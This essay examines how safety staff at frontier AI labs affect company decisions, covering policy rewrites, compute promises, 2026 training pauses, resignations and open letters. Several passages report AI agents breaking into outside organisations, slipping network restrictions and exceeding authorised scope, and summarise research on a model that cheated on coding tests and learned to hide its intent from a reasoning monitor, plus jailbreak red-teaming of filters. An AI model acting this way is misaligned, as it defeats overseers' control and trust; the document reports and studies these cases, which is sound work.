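Until 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some stronger ones, such as security against state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and to release a Risk Report every three to six months.

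Karnofsky had pushed for this change for about a year and led the rewrite, helping to remove the framework's most demanding promise. This is one of the best-documented cases of a safety employee changing a framework.

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's promise was doing harm. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Anthropic would then have had to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers, and he thinks it could not have done so in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. He did not expect rivals to slow down too. Staff also knew that the company might have to stop if they judged a model to have crossed a threshold. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not that capable, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

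The test results were also unclear. Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company that stopped work because of such evidence would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

Williams and Freund were more worried. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report while defending a release would attract much less attention. But they had never thought a pause likely. The original policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They eventually decided it was better for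 Anthropic to be honest about what it would do. Even so, they thought it could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

Competition explains the change at least as well as Karnofsky's efforts do. Anthropic cited ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements that it could hardly meet alone. Karnofsky says the main reason was to correct design flaws, and that he already knew the prospects for regulation were poor. Facing the same rivals, Anthropic would probably have got out of the pledge without him, perhaps by using the exception at the last moment. He may have mainly changed the timing, how openly the company retreated and what replaced the pledge.

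Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and a review conducted before the company starts using a model internally.

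To hold the company to its current rules, staff can report violations anonymously, and those with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted Risk Reports. But an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous can no longer cite a public promise to stop.

### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Sutskever, the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

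Quartz reports one insider's complaint that OpenAI never made clear whether its promise of computing power for safety meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the company could have kept it while giving safety a shrinking share of the total. As a hypothetical example, if the total had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

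OpenAI apparently gave the team much less computing power than it promised. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised allocation, only a far smaller amount from a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to reports that Quartz cites. The New Yorker later found that the team had received 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI has since said that it is keeping the commitment, which it describes as covering safety work in general, although the 2023 announcement had presented it as support for the new team's effort.

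OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company folded the team into its wider research. Some of the work presumably continued, so the loss to safety is hard to measure. But Superalignment largely failed as an attempt by safety staff to secure resources, because nobody could make the company keep the public promise the team's leaders had won.

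OpenAI's refusals of Superalignment's requests for computing power are discouraging for the ten employees in *Ten people on the inside*, who would have far less standing than Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. His case may be unusually bad, however, because he had taken part in the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Many people later wondered whether Altman had pushed him out, and the refusals may partly reflect that conflict. Anthropic's staff had an advantage when they worked on ASL-3 because company policy required safeguards before certain models could launch, so colleagues who wanted a launch had a reason to help. At OpenAI, any computing power that Superalignment did not get went to other teams.

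OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, as Platformer first reported. The team had six or seven members and had worked since 2024 to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation, moved the members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. The team's work was closer to communication than to alignment research, so closing it probably reduced OpenAI's safety work much less than closing the Superalignment team did.

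### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training or releases in the second half of 2026.

| Month | Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| August | Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
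| September | OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent got around network restrictions during training |
| September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

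The companies announced the August decisions themselves. Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release.

The break-ins almost certainly prompted the August pauses. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi recounts that before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it noticed this only after the attack. Its monitoring had therefore missed a problem that later helped to justify a pause. Safety staff may have asked for better controls earlier, but the weakness became impossible to ignore only after an attack on another company. OpenAI confirmed in a November report on its new security rules that it had postponed releases and paused training to strengthen its controls, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees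 Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*.

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety work affects releases. OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month because of its own test results. Without those tests, it might have discovered the problem through its customers. But the decision followed a summer of break-ins, which gave executives strong reasons to avoid another. The case for staff influence would be much stronger if OpenAI had shelved a model over similar results in June. It would also help to know whether safety staff had to persuade executives or whether the executives already agreed.

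Anthropic's decision in November to delay training is harder to attribute to an incident. Amodei said the company had begun requiring a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models and needed time to meet it. He said it acted "proactively" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January (Associated Press, via WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In some cases it was worried that its safeguards against misuse were too weak (Entrepreneur, *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*).

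These steps weaken Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. The loss may be smaller in practice, because Anthropic can improve its training data and methods while it waits. Shortly before the announcement, METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A short delay does less harm to a company improving that quickly. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but there was no clear sign that investors saw the delay as a serious loss.

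Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It then said it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. This second group is about 2% of its workforce, but would nearly double its safety staff by Glass.ai's disputed count. For the employees who wanted to work on safety, a capabilities job did lead to it, although the company's decision gave them the opportunity.

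*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between the power of AI and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. Some researchers wanted to limit access to the most advanced models, and others wanted to halt further training. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay six days later, but a spokesperson had already mentioned it in reply to the story, so the article cannot have caused it. The employees' worries may have caused the delay if they had raised them with executives first.

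At Anthropic, it may be impossible to separate the effect of employсees' pressure from that of the leaders' own views. In its August post about the pauses, which Fortune (2026) quotes, the company said some senior leaders and many employees had signed the July letter on pacing AI development. The break-ins may have influenced the November decision, although Amodei says no incident caused it. They had increased public pressure on the industry and given Anthropic's leaders new evidence that the company's controls were inadequate.

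Steven Adler told Fortune in September that the first round of pauses was a good start but that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Part of Anthropic's November programme addresses this kind of criticism. The company plans to experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses its newest models to develop more powerful ones, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can drop the wait whenever it chooses.

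People can also support either view of the company by choosing different examples. In October, Amodei listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political support, including strict filtering of requests about biology, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose own list included Anthropic's compute deals, its work on custom chips and the loss of the pledge to pause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the decisions Amodei named hurt the company, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left it little choice, in ways not always obvious to the public. An employee might therefore take credit for a decision to which the company had few alternatives.

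### Research done inside the labs

Many safety employees do research and take no part in release decisions. 80,000 Hours thinks they may do better work inside a lab, where they can use stronger models and have more computing power, more information and better collaborators. These advantages help some projects more than others.

Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers are the easiest safety work to connect with a product. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper by the company's researchers from January 2025, describes the method. The researchers wrote rules that separate forbidden requests from harmless ones, used a model to generate examples of both, and trained filters on them. In a test with 10,000 attempts to get forbidden answers, the filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the share of ordinary traffic that was blocked by about 0.4 percentage points and the cost of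 running the model by about 24%.

Outsiders could have developed the basic idea by training similar filters on a freely available model. But they could not have measured how often the filters got in the way of Claude's real users, or persuaded Anthropic's other departments to adopt them. The method is published, and Anthropic says that some other companies now use classifiers against biological weapons. A rival still has to fit the filters to its own products and accept the cost.

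Anthropic's later work on attacking its own classifiers depended more on inside access. In February 2026, the company set out to build a method that could find ways around them at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Staff built an automated system and compared its findings with those from bounties run between April and September.

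That comparison required confidential reports of weaknesses in the filters, and the company judged its own success. The system makes Claude safer only when somebody fixes the weaknesses it finds. The company can't safely share all of it with outsiders, because a tool that defeats protections against biological weapons could help people trying to build them. Independent researchers could still copy the general approach and try it on less dangerous subjects.

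In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied a model that wrote out its reasoning before it acted and sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests had run. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating in the cases they measured, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. The researchers then penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, it still cheated but stopped stating its intention in its reasoning.

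The researchers needed inside access to run this experiment on one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, because the company hides the full reasoning from customers and outsiders can't train the model. Other developers can apply the lesson without seeing that model, by leaving their own models' reasoning alone during training and using it to detect bad behaviour. The paper's effect on released models is harder to establish than the classifiers' effect, because the paper mainly advises developers against something they might otherwise have done.

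By November 2026, some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly concealed how they reached their answers or given human monitors misleading explanations, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Developers may have trained them, perhaps unintentionally, in the way Baker's group advised against. More capable models may also learn to hide their reasoning without such training. If so, following the advice would protect a lab for less time than the researchers had hoped.

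## Resignations, open letters and other dissent by staff

An employee who cannot change her lab's decisions through her ordinary work can still speak up, whether to her managers, the board, a regulator or the public, or she can resign. Both depend on her having taken the job in the first place. A software engineer at a bank can say that OpenAI's models are dangerous, but she cannot report that OpenAI ignored a test result last week, and her resignation from the bank would not affect OpenAI.

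Someone with a job offer can use a weaker version of the second lever by declining the offer and explaining why, as Amodei asks Anthropic's recruits to do. He said in 2024 that after five recruits have done this, "the other company gets really sick of it" (Sukheja, *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*). The company probably minds because these recruits are all going to work for a competitor.

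Dissent by staff has some force because labs find skilled staff hard to replace. A venture capitalist writing for Brookings thinks losing staff could be fatal to an AI lab, though not to most technology companies, but doubts that any one employee can stop a release, since executives control the budgets. The chance to dissent from inside is a good reason to take a lab job only if dissenting changes something.

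### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI

Anthropic's founders are usually said to have left OpenAI around the end of 2020 because they thought it did not take safety seriously enough, an explanation that IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* repeats. Amodei's own account is less specific. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that they wanted to build powerful AI more cautiously and in a way that earned trust. He denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or over selling AI products, since he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He also thought it unproductive to keep arguing with somebody else's vision, so on this account he had given up on changing OpenAI from within by the time he left.

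OpenAI lost much of its senior safety staff within a few months. Those who left included Amodei, the vice-president of research; his sister Daniela, the vice-president of safety and policy; Jack Clark, who ran policy; and Chris Olah, who led interpretability research. Christiano left separately at about the same time. Jan Leike joined in January 2021 and later led alignment research, so OpenAI replaced part of what it had lost.

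There is little sign that the departures made OpenAI more careful. Their main effects came through Anthropic, which some of the departing staff founded. Its safety framework set an example for other labs, but the company also became another competitor in the race to develop frontier AI.

The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI may also have made the two companies less willing to cooperate. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains why he quit Anthropic in about August 2026, after working there for nearly two years and rising to lead a research infrastructure team. He believes the founders were sincere, but argues that employees who think their company is the one most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. IT之家 reports that he also thinks Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI has alienated the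 people it hoped to influence by example. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk more, though he accepts that the distrust has historical causes. If he is right, the founders' departure made it harder to build the good faith that Expert 11 thought would matter most.

### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises later reporting that he had allegedly misled directors, most notably by making one believe that another wanted a third removed. About 95% of staff then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back within five days.

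Most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees together overruled a board that had the legal right to choose the chief executive, the clearest demonstration of staff power in the history of the labs. Leike and three other employees known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed the staff letter, although Leike separately called on the board to resign.

The 95% of staff who signed did not necessarily oppose caution. The board had barely explained its decision, and the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. An employee who feared catastrophe might also have preferred that the team stay at OpenAI under its non-profit board rather than move to Microsoft, where it would have had no such board.

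But the revolt mainly benefited Altman, the company's investors and employees who wanted to sell shares. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 after an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the investigators gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

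The threat worked because Microsoft was ready to employ everyone. If the employees had carried it out, most of them would have continued the same research there. Employees who want AI to slow down cannot easily make the same kind of threat, because no rival will hire them to do less AI research.

### The 2024 departures and the silence agreements

Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had left OpenAI in the few months before mid-May 2024. OpenAI reportedly fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April for leaking information, though it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

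Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned after disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities and struggling to get enough computing power. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He gave up equity to be free to criticise the company.

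Kokotajlo had to make that choice because OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to disparage the company. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred departing staff from revealing that it existed. The news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements or take their shares.

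This is the strongest example of dissent by former staff having an effect. OpenAI changed a specific policy almost at once, and no new law or accident explains the change. Journalists and public anger supplied much of the pressure, but they needed former employees willing to risk a great deal of money. Anthropic followed in July 2024, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. These changes protected only the freedom to criticise, though, and did not alter how either company trained or released its models.

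OpenAI also created a board committee on safety and security two weeks after Leike left. Its first members included Altman, who left the committee that September. The resignations probably led OpenAI to create it sooner, although the company was about to train a new model and had other reasons to reassure people.

In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published the "Right to Warn" letter, which called for a way for staff to act if a lab endangers the public, as *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* recounts. They asked companies to do four things:

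- Stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk.
- Let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body.
- Support a culture of open criticism.
- Not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current employees signed anonymously. California's AI safety law of 2025 later protected lab employees who report catastrophic risks and required large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The letter had helped to put such protections on the agenda, but lawmakers and campaigners were also working on them, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed to the law.

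### Did they leave in protest?

Not every departure by a safety researcher is a protest. Buck Shlegeris wrote in the discussion of *Ten people on the inside* that he had talked to many people who left labs because they thought the company was too reckless. He would not usually call their departures protests, and most of them have not directly criticised their old employer. He said they mainly found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere.

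Another commenter thought that only one or two people had left to protest against poor safety policies, and that none of them had seen staying as viable. Others objected that about six had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, and had certainly used their departures to protest, whatever their reasons for going.

One participant, who had left OpenAI, said that distrust of its leaders had been a significant factor in the decision, but bad safety policies had not. The participant did wish that OpenAI would improve its security. Before leaving over security, though, the participant would have tried harder to find out what protections the company already had and would have raised specific objections internally. The participant also admitted that many policies safety people had promoted, including some of the participant's own, were mostly for show.

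Whether a lab could have kept someone who resigned depends partly on why they left. More computing power or a friendlier manager might keep someone whose research is going badly, but not someone who thinks the chief executive is dishonest. Outsiders can learn from either kind of departure only if the person explains why they left.

### Executives sign a letter from the staff

In July 2026, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace. The statement had 1,171 signatures by 29 July, and more people signed later.

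The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and four of his co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief AI scientist. Amodei already had the authority to slow his own company. He and the others were asking the government to help solve a problem they thought no company could solve alone, so signing was hardly dissent against management.

*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed that the industry might need to pace AI development, and that Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment. These endorsements were easy to give, because the signatories had not asked any company to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi thinks this restraint was one of the letter's strengths, because people could sign if they wanted the option of slowing down,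 even if they didn't think it was time to use it or were unsure about the danger to humanity.

The signatories disagreed about much else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The number of signatures therefore overstates support for an actual slowdown.

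John Schulman, who had moved from OpenAI to the start-up Thinking Machines, thought the letter was valuable because it helped establish common knowledge. An employee may think that AI is moving too fast but say nothing because she assumes her colleagues disagree. After more than a thousand of them have signed, both she and her chief executive know that many share her worry.

It is hard to show that the letter did more than this. Altman suggested in a podcast interview on 28 July that the industry might have to pace AI development, but OpenAI had disclosed the previous week that its models had broken into another company. The training pauses in August also followed that break-in. Employees may have made their executives more willing to respond, but the break-in would have put pressure on the executives anyway.

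### Coxon's resignation and the response

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. He told Axios that he had been at the company for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, he pledged in November to donate his equity.

Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His warning therefore contained little evidence of misconduct, but it included an account of his colleagues that an outsider could not have given. He said some of them expressed fears in private that they softened for the press. Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, could then confirm part of his account.

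Safety researchers had also publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic in February (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). The response to Coxon was broader than to earlier staff warnings and included lawmakers who seldom take much part in AI debates, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. One House Democrat told Solender that Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special House session on AI (Mint, *‘They want to slow down’*).

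Much of the legislation that politicians discussed that week was already under way. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors on 9 September, but the legislature must have passed it before Coxon's post. Six members of the House had proposed compulsory security audits in July. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had begun working together on a ban on superintelligence the week before, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, citing concern about AI accelerating its own development after the company's agents had gone rogue.

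Coxon probably made it harder for politicians to ignore these proposals. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after his post and grew further when chief executives also called for a slowdown. But that attention may not lead to a change in policy. Common Dreams quotes a Public Citizen campaigner complaining that the only protections in the United States were still "completely voluntary".

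Coxon told NBC News that Congress should let the leading labs regulate themselves while it worked out a lasting way to slow AI down, because he thought the labs' leaders sincerely wanted to slow down. This would leave much to the discretion of the companies he had accused of irresponsibility the week before.

Within days, Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who did similar work at Google, said they were resigning too, according to Mint. On 3 October, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he was leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on safety. He urged AI companies to learn from safety experts in other industries, according to Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. His proposal was more specific than Coxon's warning.

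The most concrete step a company took in the following months was Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model. Zarkesh had published his letter four days earlier, and Coxon had resigned almost three months earlier. Both men added to the pressure on the company, but no evidence connects either of them to the decision.

### The risk of speaking up from inside

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company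 was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied OpenAI's apparent suggestion that he had leaked its intellectual property.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the reasons the three reported for their firings were weak and probably a pretext, partly because each reported different reasons even though OpenAI fired them all at the same hour. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the firings resulted from a leak investigation. OpenAI has not published its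 evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished dissent.

The firings could deter other staff in either case. Employees who work with outside evaluators have to share some information with them, and if OpenAI does not explain what the three did wrong, those employees may share less than the rules allow. Aschenbrenner's case in 2024 raised the same problem. He later said OpenAI had fired him for sharing a planning document with three outside researchers for comment, which he considered normal practice.

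Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors into the company. OpenAI repeated the promise the next day, and by mid-November it had what Zvi calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". OpenAI had made the promise before the firings, so the researchers may at most have made it harder to break.

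Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, still wants lab employees to object loudly and sometimes to resign in public. He thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. He thinks it works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because executives fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make hiring harder. His view of employees' influence is more optimistic than the one in 80,000 Hours' guide to lab jobs.

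One of Wiblin's examples is a draft federal law that Anthropic had privately promoted. The draft would let only the commerce secretary ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, limit each order to 45 days, and override most of the leading state AI laws. After fierce criticism online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law. Wiblin thought the company still had not agreed to let states stop a model, and he urged employees to keep objecting. But the public criticism explains the concession at least as well as anything staff said internally.

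### Staying or leaving

A resignation may warn the public, but it also removes someone who might have made the lab safer. In the May 2024 EA Forum discussion *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, one participant assumed that the world should want more safety-conscious people at OpenAI even if the company had gone badly wrong. Another replied that the people who quit must have considered this, which made their decision to leave more alarming. Participants also noted that someone who quits may simply be burnt out, and that quitting can help persuade a company to change.

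The loss from a resignation is greatest at labs with very few safety staff, and Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave those labs. If one of his ten people on the inside resigns, the lab loses a tenth of its worried employees, whereas a safety researcher who leaves Anthropic reduces its safety staff by less than 1%, even by Glass.ai's low count.

The commenter who thought few people had left in protest replied that Shlegeris greatly overestimates how much influence and computing power the ten would have. People who have worked at such a company know more about this than he does, and several concluded they could achieve nothing by staying. Another commenter answered that staying would have been viable for someone willing to tolerate an unpleasant workplace and focus on getting safety measures implemented. The two commenters are partly talking about different jobs. Superalignment's researchers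 needed a lot of computing power for ambitious projects, while someone who only wants to monitor how the company uses its own models might manage with little.

Leaving is also hard to reverse. An employee who stays can keep objecting and still resign later, when she may know more or have more colleagues willing to join her. But waiting has a downside if her work makes models more powerful, and her warning is of little use if it comes after the important decisions.

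The chance to resign publicly is not a good reason to take a capabilities job either. Coxon did pretraining research for three years. If he was an average member of a group of 1,000 people who set the pace of AI, he brought powerful AI forward by about 26 hours, or less if somebody else would have done much of his work. His warning may well have been worth that. But it got more than 115 million views, which is extraordinary, and an applicant who expects to resign one day should expect a far smaller audience.

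The effect of a resignation also depends on the lab. Axios thought Coxon's departure particularly striking because Anthropic had a reputation for caution. A resignation from a lab that everyone already considers careless tells the public less, and that lab is less likely to replace the person who left with someone else who worries about safety. A safety employee therefore has more reason to stay at a careless lab than at a careful one, provided that the careless lab lets her do useful work.

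## Effects on the employee, and the alternatives outside the labs

Someone who joins a lab intending to object or resign if necessary may, after three years, see nothing to object to. She may have learned something that justifies her new view, or she may have changed her mind through value drift, without a good argument. 80,000 Hours counts character as part of career capital because a job can shape attitudes that affect everything a person does afterwards.

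### How a lab job might change someone

Colleagues are the most obvious influence. In the survey by 80,000 Hours, Expert 4 described how somebody might join OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, make friends among AI researchers, come to admire the systems they build, and end up agreeing that AI risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced her when she started. Expert 1 had noticed that people at labs tend to hold or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and conformity explained much of this.

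80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of an employee's views is unlikely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. A smaller change could still matter. An employee whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to 5% would still call herself worried, but she might no longer think it was worth arguing for a delayed release.

Her standards for her own work can also slip. During the dispute over 80,000 Hours' job board, one critic doubted that OpenAI would ever openly order a dedicated safety researcher to work on capabilities, but expected it to propose projects that were each a little further from safety. Over time, the researcher would go from asking how much a project was likely to help to asking whether she could be sure it never would. A friend of the critic had thought carefully about a job at OpenAI and decided it was good alignment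 work, but a few months after quitting was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. This is one secondhand story, but if it is typical, employees are poor judges of whether their jobs have changed them.

Money can have a similar effect. Labs pay staff partly in shares, which employees earn gradually, so anyone who leaves early gives up the shares they haven't yet earned. The shares also give an employee a personal interest in decisions she should judge impartially. If she holds $5 million in shares and her warning about a model cuts the price by 20%, she loses $1 million. She might sincerely misjudge the danger because she wants the model to be safe, or she might see the danger and keep quiet.

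Employees have often been unable to reduce this conflict by selling their shares. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by people who had worked there for at least two years, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. One employee believes many colleagues who wanted to donate used the proceeds of such sales to exercise options on more Anthropic shares. For tax reasons, this could greatly increase the amount they could later donate, but it also tied more of their wealth to the company.

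Limits on speech affect the public more than the employee. OpenAI once threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company, but current employees can face restrictions even without such a threat. They know confidential information, may need permission to write about their work, and may not want to embarrass their friends. Carlsmith adds that people scrutinise a lab employee's opinions differently, which can make it easier to say nothing.

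### Whether lab staff think differently because of their jobs

Surveys can show whether lab staff and outsiders disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The academics were more sceptical that AI would start improving itself at an explosive rate.

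On this question, lab staff took a frightening possibility more seriously than outsiders did, which is not the change Expert 4 feared. However, someone who expects explosive progress may think it more urgent for her own company to win. The sample of 25 is small and may be unrepresentative, since the researchers invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

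*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 people and sorts them into AI safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. These categories do not separate lab staff from everyone else, because a safety researcher may work at Anthropic or at a university, and most of the AI industry is outside the frontier labs.

Even a large and reliable difference in views between lab employees and other researchers would not prove that lab jobs change people's views. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers think alignment will be easy, and that they are three times as likely as the others to take a lab job. Three-quarters of the recruits will then think alignment is easy before they start work. If the most worried employees later resign, the gap will widen even though nobody has changed their mind.

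Insiders may also be right, since they see unreleased models and know which safeguards failed in testing. If an employee becomes less afraid because a safeguard worked better than she expected, she has responded to evidence. To separate learning and selection from drift, a researcher could ask people about their views and their reasons before they joined a lab and again two years later, and compare them with similar people who had turned down an offer. No such study appears to exist.

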